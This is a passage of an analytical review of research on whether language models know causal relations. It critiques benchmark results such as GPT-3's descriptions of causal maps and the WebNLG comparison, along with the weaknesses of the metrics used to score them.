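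Sharma later co-wrote *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, which extends such tests to whole causal graphs. One test gives the model a dataset's name and list of variables, and asks for the causal arrows between them. On Asia, a small graph about lung disease that researchers have used since 1988, the model reproduced every arrow. F1 scores were much lower, between 0.36 and 0.49, in three of the tests on larger graphs.

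The researchers then ran the same test on four graphs from recent scientific work, and the model got nothing right on any of them. One was a graph of how COVID-19 affects the lungs, with 11 variables and 20 arrows. But when the researchers went through that graph one variable at a time, asking the model what each one causes, its F1 score was 0.60. Its precision and recall imply that it drew ten arrows, nine of them correct. The best purely statistical method scored 0.28 on data the researchers had simulated from the graph.

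This is better evidence for the view than the high scores on famous benchmarks, because the model could not reproduce the graph from memory and still found almost half of it. Its training data may well have covered many of the individual links, since doctors knew a lot about failing lungs before COVID-19. On a graph of bus delays in Sweden, which far fewer people have written about, the model scored 0.31, while the best statistical method scored 0.59.

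The model's arrows were also useful as a prior on the COVID-19 graph. A standard algorithm called PC, which looks for pairs of variables that become independent once others are held fixed, scored 0.07 by itself. Starting from the model's arrows, it scored 0.71, which was also better than the model alone.

Newer models have memorised some graphs but not others. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) tested whether OpenAI's gpt-5-nano could list the arrows of several well-known networks. The model reproduced the Asia network almost perfectly. For a network about property prices with 27 variables, it listed 25 variables, only two of which were in the network, and got no arrows right. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) found that large open models could name six or seven of the seven variables in one benchmark, while most small models named three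 or fewer. On a benchmark with 15 variables, three of the large models named between seven and nine.

*Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) points out that a model that fails such a test because it can't recall the variable names may still have encountered the causal relations indirectly. It reports results on one popular biology benchmark separately because the model may already have seen it.

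Knowing causal facts also doesn't guarantee that a model can spot a causal claim in a text. *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 open models could tell if a passage stated a causal link. The best model averaged 49.57% under strict marking, which counted "Scientists believe X causes Y" as non-causal. One small model averaged about 1%, which on a yes-or-no question suggests trouble with the answer format as well as with causality.

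### How reading can teach more than correlation

Pearl has argued that a system that only optimises a property of observed data, any property, stays at the level of association. Language models learn by reading and never run an experiment during pretraining, so the argument seems to apply to them. Lampinen and colleagues reply that passive learning is different from learning from observational data. A chemist's record of what happened when she mixed two liquids is still experimental data when somebody else reads it. The internet contains many such records, from journal articles to forum posts by people fixing their code, and they often explain the result.

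Besides facts, a reader could learn from these records how to change one thing at a time, see what happens, and use the result. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by training a small network only to predict an expert's actions. Each round used a new causal graph over five variables, A to E. The expert first set each variable in turn and watched the others, then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. In the training data, D never affected E, even indirectly.

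The researchers then let the network act in worlds where D was the strongest influence on E. It ran the experiments, found the link and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's significantly better than they matched simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or following the correlations. So it had learned a method that worked on a causal relation absent from its training. However, it had to run the experiments at test time, because watching alone was not enough.

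Explanations strongly affected what the networks learned. In another task, the network earned a reward for picking the odd one out among objects that varied in colour, shape and texture. During training, the right object was unusual in all three ways at once, so the rewards gave no evidence about which one counted. When the researchers then separated the three, networks also trained to predict explanations about shape chose by shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture.

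The last experiment used a real language model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which had no training beyond predicting text. Lampinen and colleagues described the odd-one-out task in words. The model had to choose experiments to find out which feature mattered, then pick an object. Its prompt contained four worked episodes in which the feature that mattered was always one of two, such as colour or shape. Chinchilla could then handle an episode where texture mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

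This counts against the claim that a text-trained model can do no more than "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data", a phrase Lampinen and colleagues quote from Willig and others. Chinchilla could not have learned from its training text which feature mattered in a new episode. But it was given four examples, which the researchers had picked because they worked well on the other two features, so the result does not show competence without examples. The tasks were also small, with a handful of variables and few possible experiments.

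### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that makes good decisions under enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, regardless of how the agent was built or trained.

Suppose a gardener decides each evening whether to cover the plants. Covering is right if there is frost and wrong if there isn't, and both mistakes cost the same, so the gardener should cover whenever frost is more likely than not. We want to know how likely the gardener thinks frost is, without asking. We announce that on a random share q of nights somebody will heat the field and prevent frost. If the chance of frost was p, it is now (1 − q)p, and a perfect gardener stops covering when this falls below one half. If that happens at q = 0.375, then

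p = 1 / (2 × (1 − 0.375)) = 0.8.

Now we move the field into the valley and repeat the exercise. If the gardener stops at q = 1/6, the chance of frost there is 0.6. We have learned from the gardener's decisions alone how much moving the field changes the chance of frost.

The theorem does this for whole systems. A local intervention changes a variable without reference to the others, by fixing its value, for example, or adding a constant. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent knows which change has happened and chooses well under every local intervention on every relevant variable, and under random mixtures of them. They make two assumptions about the task:

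- The agent's choice has no effect on the parts of the environment that determine its payoff, just as covering plants doesn't change the weather.
- The best choice depends on the probabilities in the environment, so that the agent can't get by with one fixed answer.

For almost all such tasks, the agent's optimal choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the payoff. Real agents make mistakes, so a second theorem allows for regret, the gap between the agent's expected payoff and the best possible one. When regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it, and the model may miss weak causal links. Conversely, a third theorem shows that a good enough causal model is sufficient for an agent to choose well under such changes.

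None of this conflicts with the causal hierarchy theorem. Good decisions under interventions already contain information about interventions, so we can draw causal conclusions from them. But an agent can't learn to make such decisions from data that leave the causal structure undetermined. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that training may reward an agent for having a causal model without providing enough information to learn one.

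Applying the theorem to a language model would first require showing that the model is robust in the required sense, and models whose answers change with the wording of a question are far from that. Even if a model were robust, its pretraining task is to predict text, which people write, so coping with every change to that process would require a causal model of writers. Writers know about frost, so a model of them might have to include a model of frost, but the theorem doesn't establish this. Richens and Everitt cite the results of Kıcıman and colleagues and say that how models achieve them is debated.

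The theorem also doesn't cover how the agent works internally. "Learned a causal model" means that somebody could reconstruct one from the agent's choices. The gardener could have only a long list of rules about when to cover the plants and still count as having learned a causal model.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extended the approach to agents whose actions do affect their surroundings. Here the agent pursues goals made up of a sequence of steps, in an environment with finitely many states, all of them visible to the agent and reachable from one another. Its choices reveal the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

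√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where n is the largest number of steps in a goal and δ is the agent's failure rate relative to a perfect agent. For an event with probability one half, an agent that never does worse than a perfect one on goals of up to 51 steps pins the probability down to within 0.1. One that succeeds only half as often as a perfect agent, so that δ = 0.5, still pins it down to within about 0.14.

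They also prove that an agent can be perfect at one-step goals without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities. That result is about choosing actions to reach a state, whereas a network in pretraining has to output probabilities and doesn't act. So it doesn't show that next-token prediction can't produce a world model, even though training scores one token at a time.

### Learned from text, but before any example

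Someone who thinks of models as causal parrots can accept nearly all of this and still object that the competence came from data. Defenders of pretraining can agree, because they use "inherent" to mean available without further examples. A doctor's knowledge similarly came from medical school, but the doctor doesn't have to relearn medicine from each patient.

In that sense, GPT-4's scores without examples are direct evidence for the view, at least on everyday causal questions. But they don't isolate the effect of pretraining, because GPT-4 was trained further before its release, possibly on causal questions. Chinchilla had no further training but was given four examples. The original davinci had no further training and no examples, and it scored at about chance on the Tübingen pairs.

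## The view that causality is absent at first but learned from a few examples

The claim that GPT-3 has to learn causality from examples comes from an experiment in which it described causal maps in English. A causal map is a diagram of how somebody thinks a problem works. Its nodes are things that can increase or decrease, such as "amount of rain" but not "weather". Each arrow has a polarity. If somebody believes that more financial insecurity leads to more homelessness, an arrow marked as an increase runs from "financial insecurity" to "homelessness". Unlike a structural causal model, the map has no equations, and its arrows represent opinions.

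### Why people want causal maps in words

Researchers who study problems like obesity often interview experts one at a time, draw a small map with each, and then merge the maps. The merged map is often hard to follow, even though the small ones are easy. *Faithful Narratives from Complex Conceptual Models* (2025) cites a critic who compared a well-known obesity map, with 108 nodes and 304 arrows, to "a spilled plate of spaghetti". Experts struggle to get information out of such maps, even with interactive software, but they are used to reading reports.

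A very simple program could write the report by turning each arrow in the map into "A increases B" or "A decreases B". It would never get a polarity wrong, but hundreds of such sentences would be tedious to read. A language model can vary the verbs and combine related arrows into one sentence. The map already contains the causal claims, so the main reason to use a language model here is for better prose.

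Shrestha, Mielke and colleagues (2022), in *Automatically Explaining a Model*, built a system that did this with GPT-3. Their software first found clusters of closely connected nodes. Within each cluster, it started from the node with the most outgoing arrows and followed them outwards, limiting how far it went, how many neighbours it took from each node, and how often it reused a node. This produced small fragments without loops. The software then linearised each fragment by writing its arrows one after another as a line of text, with markers for cause, effect and polarity.

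People wrote sentences for the fragments, and the researchers used about 500 of these fragment-sentence pairs per map to fine-tune Curie, the second-largest GPT-3 model. Two raters scored its output from 1 to 5. Faithfulness averaged about 4.8 for fragments with two or three nodes but fell below 4 for those with six or more. In one case, Curie added that physical activity "can not give anyone superhuman powers".

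One sentence that the researchers listed as correct has a less obvious problem. In the fragment, a neighbourhood's low socio-economic status decreases access to healthcare and increases involvement in violence. Curie wrote that socio-economic status "can have a direct impact on" both. The sentence is fluent and mentions every concept, but it omits the direction of each effect.

### The experiment with fewer examples

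Writing hundreds of sentences for every new map takes a lot of work, so Phatak and colleagues tested how well GPT-3 could do with fewer. They used the same two maps as Shrestha and colleagues. One covers youth suicide in the United States, with 361 nodes and 946 arrows from interviews with 15 experts. The other covers obesity, with 98 nodes and 177 arrows from 19 experts. They divided the maps into parts of two to four nodes, and eight people independently wrote sentences describing them. This gave 588 graph-sentence pairs for suicide, of which 177 were kept for testing, and 625 for obesity, of which 188 were kept.

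With its markers spelled out in words, one input from the suicide map reads:

start; cause: Peers you can talk to; increase; effect: Protective environment; end

The human reference sentence is "Having more peers you can talk to can create protective environment."

Every input came in two versions. The first kept the polarity tag, while the second replaced it with a neutral connector that still showed which concept affected which.

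The researchers tested both versions zero-shot, with three examples, and after fine-tuning. The three-example prompt began with the instruction "Complete the given prompts", then gave three randomly chosen training pairs and the new input. For fine-tuning, they made five passes through the training pairs because the smaller models did badly after one or two.

They repeated all this with four sizes of GPT-3: Ada (350 million parameters), Babbage (1.3 billion), Curie (6.7 billion) and Davinci (175 billion). They also tried two levels of randomness in the output, which gave similar results.

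Without the tag, anyone would find some polarities hard to guess. The obesity map has an arrow from "routine practices in hospital" to "breastfeeding knowledge", marked as a decrease, so in the reference sentence, improving the practices decreases the knowledge. Most readers would guess the opposite. The experts presumably meant routines that interfere with breastfeeding, but this isn't clear from the label. A model that guessed "increases" would be wrong about the map, but the error would be weak evidence about its grasp of causality.

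### What the scores measure

Phatak and colleagues compared each generated sentence with the human one using four automatic metrics, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

- ROUGE-L, one of the measures in *ROUGE* (2004), finds the longest series of words that both sentences contain in the same order, even if other words come in between.
- Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, introduced a metric of that name that matches single words and also accepts words with the same stem or a similar meaning.
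- The metric in *BERTScore* (2019) uses a language model called BERT to represent tokens as lists of numbers, then pairs each token with the most similar one in the other sentence.
- The metric in *QuestEval* (2021) generates questions and checks whether the texts give matching answers, so it is the closest of the four to a test of facts.

None of them checks polarity directly, which is a serious problem for an experiment about causality. ROUGE-L shows how serious. If the two sentences have m and n words and share a series of L words, a common version of the score is 2L / (m + n). Suppose a model changes one word of the reference sentence above and writes "Having fewer peers you can talk to can create protective environment." This reverses the meaning of the arrow, but the two sentences still share 10 of their 11 words:

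2 × 10 / (11 + 11) = 0.91.

Now suppose it writes "A protective environment is more likely with peers to talk to." This gets the polarity right, but the longest shared series is only "more … peers … talk … to":

2 × 4 / (11 + 11) = 0.36.

Phatak and colleagues acknowledge that existing metrics can give high scores to texts that express opposite causal relationships, and call for metrics designed for causality.

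### How much three examples helped

The table gives Davinci's scores. In each cell, the first number is for inputs with the polarity tag and the second is for inputs without it.

| | ROUGE-L | QuestEval | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity, fine-tuned | 0.665 / 0.601 | 0.602 / 0.582 | 0.444 / 0.444 | 0.978 / 0.977 |
| Obesity, three examples | 0.575 / 0.541 | 0.602 / 0.582 | 0.455 / 0.432 | 0.975 / 0.974 |
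| Obesity, zero-shot | 0.422 / 0.426 | 0.413 / 0.427 | 0.361 / 0.385 | 0.967 / 0.969 |
| Suicide, fine-tuned | 0.681 / 0.677 | 0.649 / 0.627 | 0.499 / 0.490 | 0.982 / 0.981 |
| Suicide, three examples | 0.617 / 0.529 | 0.649 / 0.627 | 0.473 / 0.434 | 0.977 / 0.973 |
| Suicide, zero-shot | 0.370 / 0.429 | 0.358 / 0.383 | 0.333 / 0.367 | 0.965 / 0.967 |

With the tags, three examples closed 63% of the ROUGE-L gap between zero-shot and fine-tuning on the obesity map and 79% on the suicide map. Phatak and colleagues call the remaining difference minor, which seems reasonable for someone deciding whether to write another 300 sentences by hand.

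It is less reasonable for the suicide map without tags, where the model has to supply the polarity itself. There, Davinci's ROUGE-L fell by 0.148 from fine-tuning to three examples, and by a further 0.100 from three examples to none. METEOR fell more evenly, by 0.056 and 0.067.

In the QuestEval column, Davinci's fine-tuned and three-example scores are identical to three decimal places on both maps, with and without tags. These four matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, especially since the other metrics differ between the two settings, and somebody may have copied the numbers into the wrong rows. The possible error matters because QuestEval is the metric that measures factual content most directly. Curie's QuestEval scores do differ between the settings, by amounts that are hard to describe as "about the same" quality. When three examples replaced fine-tuning, its score with tags fell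 from 0.594 to 0.465 on obesity and from 0.647 to 0.569 on suicide.

BERTScore provides little evidence for or against this view. Ada, the smallest model, scored 0.957 on the obesity map with no examples, close to fine-tuned Davinci's 0.978.

The benefit of three examples also depended on model size. On the obesity map with tags, three examples raised Babbage's ROUGE-L only from 0.338 to 0.339, but raised Davinci's from 0.422 to 0.575. Size mattered much less after fine-tuning. Ada then scored 0.583, slightly above Davinci with three examples, although Davinci has 500 times as many parameters. So the finding that a few examples are enough applies mainly to the largest model.

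Phatak and colleagues call Davinci the best model in all cases, but their results include exceptions. Given no examples, Curie had a ROUGE-L score on the suicide map of 0.463 with tags and 0.494 without them, well above Davinci's 0.370 and 0.429. Davinci's METEOR scores were slightly higher than Curie's, so which model did better depends on the metric. Still, Davinci's low zero-shot score on this map is a poor measure of the most GPT-3 had learned in pretraining.

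### What happened without the polarity tags

Removing the tags lowered Davinci's ROUGE-L in the fine-tuned and three-example settings but raised it in the zero-shot setting, from 0.370 to 0.429 on the suicide map. This is the opposite of what we would expect if GPT-3 lacked causal knowledge, because it would then need the tags most when it had no examples to learn from. The tags may have confused the model because it had not been shown the notation in use, in which case the low zero-shot score would partly reflect trouble with the format.

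These changes also don't show how often the model got the polarity right. In an 11-word sentence like the one about peers, one wrong word lowers ROUGE-L by about 0.09. A model that got half of its polarities wrong would therefore score only about 0.045 lower on average, if its sentences were otherwise the same. Removing the tags changed Davinci's scores by between -0.088 and +0.059, so differences in wording could easily hide polarity errors.

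Fine-tuning without tags raises a further problem on the obesity map. The map has 177 arrows but 625 graph-sentence pairs, so the average arrow must appear in at least three or four pairs. Unless the researchers kept all pairs about the same arrow on one side of the split, the fine-tuned model could have learned the polarity of many test arrows from its training sentences. If this happened, it didn't help much, because removing the tags lowered fine-tuned Davinci's score more on obesity (by 0.064) than on suicide (by 0.004).

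Three examples can show the polarity of only a few arrows. If Davinci got the polarity of other arrows right without tags, it must have relied on knowledge from pretraining or on clues in the labels. For example, "Lack of knowledge of benefits to eating fruits and vegetables" sounds like something that eating more of them would reduce.

### What human readers preferred

Automatic metrics can miss a reversed meaning that a person would notice, so Phatak and colleagues also asked two annotators to compare Davinci's sentences with and without tags on 20 samples. The annotators chose the better sentence for faithfulness (reflecting the input without inventing anything) and for coverage (not leaving parts out). They did this for the fine-tuned and zero-shot settings but not the three-example one, so no human evaluation supports the main claim about learning from a few examples.

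Agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict.

| | Preferred tags, faithfulness | Agreement | Preferred tags, coverage | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity, fine-tuned | 69% | −0.50 | 65% | 0.00 |
| Obesity, zero-shot | 69% | 0.57 | 46% | 0.39 |
| Suicide, fine-tuned | 58% | −0.19 | 62% | −0.19 |
| Suicide, zero-shot | 69% | 0.33 | 73% | 1.00 |

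When the model was fine-tuned, the annotators agreed no more often than chance, and on three of the four comparisons less often. That may mean the sentences were about equally good, but it leaves little reason to trust the preference for tags in those rows. The percentages are also hard to reconcile with a design of 20 samples and two annotators, because each one is a rounded fraction of 26, such as 18/26 for 69.23%.

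The zero-shot rows are more informative because the annotators agreed more on them. For the suicide map, they preferred the sentences with tags on both criteria, but the sentences without tags scored higher on all four automatic metrics. The metrics may therefore be why tags seem to hurt a model given no examples, since a sentence could describe the arrow more faithfully while using fewer of the reference's words. The sample is too small to settle this, but the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about the reversal.

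### The conclusion and its limits

Phatak and colleagues base their claim that GPT-3 can "satisfactorily learn causality with limited training data" on the scores above, though "learn causality" is a generous description of what those scores measure. They base their claim that it doesn't inherently encode causality on a comparison with WebNLG, a dataset of ordinary facts, on which Davinci did better when given no examples.

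The researchers acknowledge that the task was narrow. They gave the model every arrow and its direction, so the task tested only the polarity and the wording. When the input included the tag, the model had the polarity too. It could then succeed by learning what the markers meant and what kind of sentence the annotators liked to write, with no causal knowledge of its own.

They also mention that they had only two maps, that the human results partly disagreed with the automatic ones, and that they tested single sentences, although a real report needs paragraphs. The results still support their practical advice. Somebody with a large causal map and GPT-3 could get readable sentences from three examples, but would still need to check the polarities.

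Later models can describe a causal map in words from instructions. Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2025), in *Causal Autoencoder-like Generation of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps with an LLM Agent*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe a map and then rebuild it from that description. This is a more direct test of whether the causal content survives than measuring overlap with a reference sentence. For a map of coeliac disease with 8 nodes and 28 arrows, the map rebuilt from the model's detailed description had 26 arrows.

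Their larger map, about depression, had 14 nodes and 180 arrows, and the model rebuilt 178. This result is less impressive because 14 nodes allow only 182 arrows between different nodes, and all the original arrows were increases. When the model rewrote the description to sound more natural, the rebuilt map had only 89 arrows, 27 of them decreases because three concepts had turned into their opposites. For example, "loss of appetite" causing fatigue became "appetite" reducing it, which changes the polarity but keeps the meaning. The model mostly dropped weak arrows and kept strong ones.

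*Automating Cause-Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar use in industry, where OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini turned entries in a table of faults and responses into explanations for plant operators. A qualitative check found the explanations accurate, with no invented equipment. In both studies, the model received the causal relations it had to describe, so the results show that it can express them faithfully, but not whether it could have supplied them itself.

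## What a comparison with non-causal graph-to-text data can show

To support their claim that GPT-3 does not inherently encode causality, Phatak and colleagues compared their two causal maps with WebNLG, a public dataset of ordinary facts. GPT-3 mostly did better on WebNLG when given no examples and better on the causal maps when given some. This difference is evidence about causality only if the datasets are otherwise alike, but they also differ in wording, notation and familiarity of content. Changing either the wording or the notation can change a score by more than the gap between the datasets.

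### WebNLG and the argument from it

Claire Gardent and colleagues built WebNLG for a competition in 2017. Its facts come from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and take the form of triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. Each input is a small set of triples, and people wrote short texts to express it. For example, one input contains the facts that Auburn, Washington is part of Pierce County and that Pierce County is in the United States.

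A causal map also consists of triples, but the relation in each one is either increase or decrease. In WebNLG the relation might be a birth year, a country or a military commander.

The argument depends on how the two kinds of data respond to examples. Write C(k) for a model's score on a causal map after k examples, W(k) for its score on WebNLG, and

G(k) = C(k) − W(k)

for the gap between them. If G is negative with no examples and positive with a few, then causal relations seem easy to learn but not something the model brought with it from pretraining.

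Even if the datasets were perfectly matched, a negative G(0) would only show that the model performs worse on causal relations than on facts. Showing that the model encodes no causality would require a C(0) no better than the score of a model without causal knowledge, and Phatak and colleagues had no such baseline.

### Where the reversal comes from

The table gives the scores of Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model. In each cell, the first number is for inputs with tags and the second is for inputs without them. Phatak and colleagues don't explain what they removed from WebNLG, which has no polarities, but it was presumably the relation labels, such as "country". (Some of the suicide scores are 0.001 lower than those given earlier, because the paper's own tables differ slightly.)

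| | WebNLG | Obesity | Suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, ROUGE-L | 0.455 / 0.361 | 0.422 / 0.426 | 0.369 / 0.428 |
| Zero-shot, METEOR | 0.316 / 0.197 | 0.361 / 0.385 | 0.332 / 0.366 |
| Zero-shot, BERTScore | 0.980 / 0.973 | 0.967 / 0.969 | 0.964 / 0.966 |
| Zero-shot, QuestEval | 0.573 / 0.421 | 0.413 / 0.427 | 0.358 / 0.383 |
| Three examples, ROUGE-L | 0.399 / 0.374 | 0.575 / 0.541 | 0.617 / 0.528 |
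| Three examples, METEOR | 0.185 / 0.282 | 0.455 / 0.432 | 0.472 / 0.434 |
| Three examples, BERTScore | 0.975 / 0.975 | 0.975 / 0.974 | 0.977 / 0.973 |
| Three examples, QuestEval | 0.510 / 0.456 | 0.602 / 0.582 | 0.649 / 0.627 |
| Fine-tuned, ROUGE-L | 0.396 / 0.316 | 0.665 / 0.601 | 0.680 / 0.676 |
| Fine-tuned, METEOR | 0.321 / 0.278 | 0.444 / 0.444 | 0.499 / 0.490 |
| Fine-tuned, BERTScore | 0.977 / 0.980 | 0.978 / 0.977 | 0.981 / 0.981 |
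| Fine-tuned, QuestEval | 0.514 / 0.573 | 0.602 / 0.582 | 0.649 / 0.627 |

With tags and no examples, WebNLG scores higher than both causal maps on ROUGE-L, BERTScore and QuestEval, but lower than both on METEOR. Without tags, it scores higher than both on BERTScore, lower than both on ROUGE-L and METEOR, and between them on QuestEval.

The version without tags matters more for the claim about causality, because the model has to supply the polarity itself. In that version, the ROUGE-L ranking doesn't reverse. The obesity map scores higher than WebNLG by 0.065 with no examples, 0.167 with three, and 0.285 after fine-tuning.

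WebNLG is also an odd comparison set because its scores fell when the model was given examples. With labels, its ROUGE-L fell from 0.455 with no examples to 0.399 with three and 0.396 after fine-tuning. Three examples lowered its METEOR from 0.316 to 0.185. Any fall in W raises G, which makes the causal maps look easier to learn. On the obesity map with tags, three examples moved the ROUGE-L gap from −0.033 to +0.176, a change of 0.209. WebNLG's fall accounts for 0.056 of that, or 27%.

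The causal maps would have overtaken WebNLG even if the WebNLG score had stayed at 0.455. But we would normally expect training on a dataset to raise a model's score on it, as it did in the results Yuan and Färber (2023) collected in *Evaluating Generative Models for Graph-to-Text Generation*. They gave 1,862 WebNLG graphs to two of OpenAI's models, with the prompt "Generate text from graph:" and no examples. They compared the scores with earlier results for T5 and BART, two much smaller models that other researchers had fine-tuned on WebNLG. All scores in the table are on a scale from 0 to 1. BLEU rewards exact matches of short word sequences.

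| | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), zero-shot | 0.204 | 0.270 | 0.456 |
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), zero-shot | 0.111 | 0.239 | 0.359 |
| BART, fine-tuned | 0.547 | 0.422 | – |
| T5, fine-tuned | 0.597 | 0.442 | – |

The ROUGE-L of 0.456 for GPT-3 is almost the same as the 0.455 that Phatak and colleagues got from Davinci, so their zero-shot score for WebNLG looks reliable. Their fine-tuned score is surprising, because Davinci's METEOR was 0.321, far below T5's 0.442. If Davinci had matched T5, the obesity map would have scored about the same as WebNLG on that metric after fine-tuning (0.444 against 0.442), and the suicide map's lead over WebNLG would have shrunk from 0.178 to 0.057. This suggests that much of the apparent fast learning of causality may be due to poor training on WebNLG, though the comparison is rough because the two studies may have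 used different versions of METEOR and different amounts of training data.

Two of the WebNLG scores may also be misplaced. The zero-shot BERTScore and QuestEval scores with labels (0.980 and 0.573) are identical to the fine-tuned scores without labels. WebNLG's largest zero-shot lead is on QuestEval, and the causal maps' QuestEval scores also repeat between settings, so relying on that lead would be unwise.

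### Names, wording and length

On the causal maps, ROUGE-L can give a higher score to a sentence with the wrong polarity than to a faithful paraphrase, as it did with the earlier sentence about peers. Another example is the obesity map's reference "Improving routine practices in hospitals decreases breastfeeding knowledge." Changing "decreases" to "increases" gives a score of 0.875, while the paraphrase "Better hospital routines leave mothers knowing less about breastfeeding" scores 0.12, or 0.24 if the software ignores word endings.

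ROUGE-L can be just as misleading on WebNLG, but there it tends to favour the model. Yuan and Färber give the example of an input stating that Abner W. Sibal fought in World War II and that Joseph Stalin was a commander in it. GPT-3 got Stalin roughly right but wrote that Sibal "was one of the battles fought during the war". Its sentence has 22 words and the human one has 16, and they share 11 words in the same order:

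2 × 11 / (22 + 16) = 0.58.

So a sentence that wrongly describes a man as a battle scores well above Davinci's zero-shot average on any of the three datasets. Eight of the 11 shared words are parts of names, which GPT-3 only had to copy from the input. "Joseph Stalin" is the only normal way to write that name, so every reasonable text about him will match the reference on those two words. But a causal concept such as "routine practices in hospital" has many reasonable paraphrases, and ROUGE-L penalises most of them.

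This could explain why the metrics rank the datasets' difficulty differently. METEOR penalises paraphrase less than ROUGE-L does, and it is the metric on which, without examples, both causal maps score higher than WebNLG, with or without tags. The explanation is speculative, because the two metrics differ in other ways. One could test it by scoring each text with the names and concept labels removed.

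The number of references may also affect scores. The WebNLG test set that Yuan and Färber used has 4,894 human texts for its 1,862 graphs, or about 2.6 each. Scoring software often compares a text with every available reference and keeps the best match. If one reference contains "was born in" and another "is a native of", a model's text can match either. With only one reference, equally good text will score lower on average. Phatak and colleagues don't report how many references they used for each WebNLG input.

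Examples also show a model how the reference writers phrase things. In the sample sentences that Phatak and colleagues print for the causal maps, the annotators use simple verbs such as "increases" and "decreases". After seeing three of these sentences, a model can copy their length and plain style. That would raise its ROUGE-L on the causal maps without changing the information it encodes about obesity or suicide.

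Scores on two non-causal datasets can differ by much more than scores on WebNLG and a causal map. Yuan and Färber also tested GPT-3 on AGENDA, in which the model has to write a scientific paper's abstract from its title, a list of its entities and a small graph of relations between them, such as "used for" and "part of". GPT-3's ROUGE-L was 0.250, compared with 0.456 on WebNLG. The difference of 0.206 is more than twice the largest zero-shot ROUGE-L gap between WebNLG and a causal map. An abstract is longer than a WebNLG sentence about a place such as Auburn, and the graph contains only a small part of the abstract's content, so the lower score is not evidence that GPT-3 encodes geography but not science.

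The choice of prompt can have a similar effect. In Yuan and Färber's study, ChatGPT tended to write far more than the graph contained. For the input about Sibal, it wrote a long tribute to his leadership and wrongly called him the commander. Its METEOR score on WebNLG was 0.239. In *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, Axelsson and Skantze (2023) told a version of the same model to express the facts briefly and add nothing else, and it scored 0.409 on the 2020 edition of WebNLG. The two editions contain different graphs, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference. But Axelsson and Skantze also saw none of the long, invented continuations that Yuan and Färber reported, and they suggest that their instructions prevented them.

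Even with that prompt, ChatGPT's rank depended heavily on the metric. It would have come fifth by METEOR among the 16 competing and baseline systems in the 2020 competition, but ninth by BLEU. Axelsson and Skantze infer that it expressed roughly the right content, but in a different order and with different word forms from the references. A zero-shot score on facts therefore partly measures how closely the model's usual phrasing matches the annotators', and the same must be true of causal maps.

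### Unfamiliar tags and informative labels

The meaning of a WebNLG label is usually clear. If "country" appears between "Pierce County" and "United States", a reader who has never seen the format can guess what to write. A causal tag is harder to interpret because it is an abbreviation for "positive" or "negative" between two noun phrases, and "positive" might indicate approval, a good outcome or a positive correlation. Three examples are enough to resolve this ambiguity, so we would expect them to help more with the causal maps than with WebNLG, even if the model already fully understood causality.

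Removing the labels creates the opposite problem. A polarity is a choice between two values, so it contains at most one bit of information. Axelsson and Skantze drew their facts from a list of 184 relations that often apply to people. Picking out one of 184 equally common relations takes

log₂ 184 ≈ 7.5 bits.

Real relations aren't equally common, so the true figure is lower, but a missing label still usually leaves much more to guess than a missing polarity. Without its label, the triple about Sibal and World War II could mean that he fought in the war, wrote about it or died in it. Phatak and colleagues found that removing the labels lowered WebNLG's zero-shot ROUGE-L by 0.094, while removing the polarity tags raised it on both causal maps. Neither comparison isolates causality, because WebNLG has the clearer notation when labels and tags are included and loses more information when they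 are removed.

Sheth, Fatemi and Fritz (2024), in *CausalGraph2LLM*, measured how much notation alone can affect models' answers about causal graphs. They gave models the same graphs in seven formats and asked six kinds of question, such as which variables directly cause a given variable and which have no causes. The variables in their synthetic graphs were numbers, so the models could answer by reading the graph, without knowing what causes what in the world. Averaged over the six questions, GPT-4's F1 score was 0.14 when the graph was written as a grid of zeros and ones, 0.77 when it was written as short sentences like "0 causes 1", and 0.81 in GraphML, a format that labels each arrow's source and target.

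The order in which the arrows were listed also affected performance, even though the information was the same. When GPT-4 had to find the variables that cause nothing, it scored 0.89 if the description started from those variables and 0.61 if it started from the variables that have no causes.

Training can improve such scores without teaching the model anything about particular causes. Sheth and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on their numbered graphs. Its score at finding variables without causes rose from 0.07 to 0.47 with the grid format, and from 0.50 to 0.81 with short sentences. The model can't have learned that one real thing causes another, because the variables in the training data were identified only by numbers. It may have learned to read the formats, follow the definitions or lay out its answers correctly. Some of the improvement that Phatak and colleagues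 saw after giving GPT-3 examples could have come about in the same way.

Sheth and colleagues then tested the models on two well-known graphs with real variables, one about car insurance and one about monitoring patients in intensive care. Each graph appeared once with its meaningful names and once with random labels. The meaningful names generally improved the models' scores, although the prompt listed every arrow and instructed the models to use only the graph. But when GPT-4 had to list the direct effects of variables in the insurance graph, the names made it more likely to include plausible-sounding effects that weren't in the graph.

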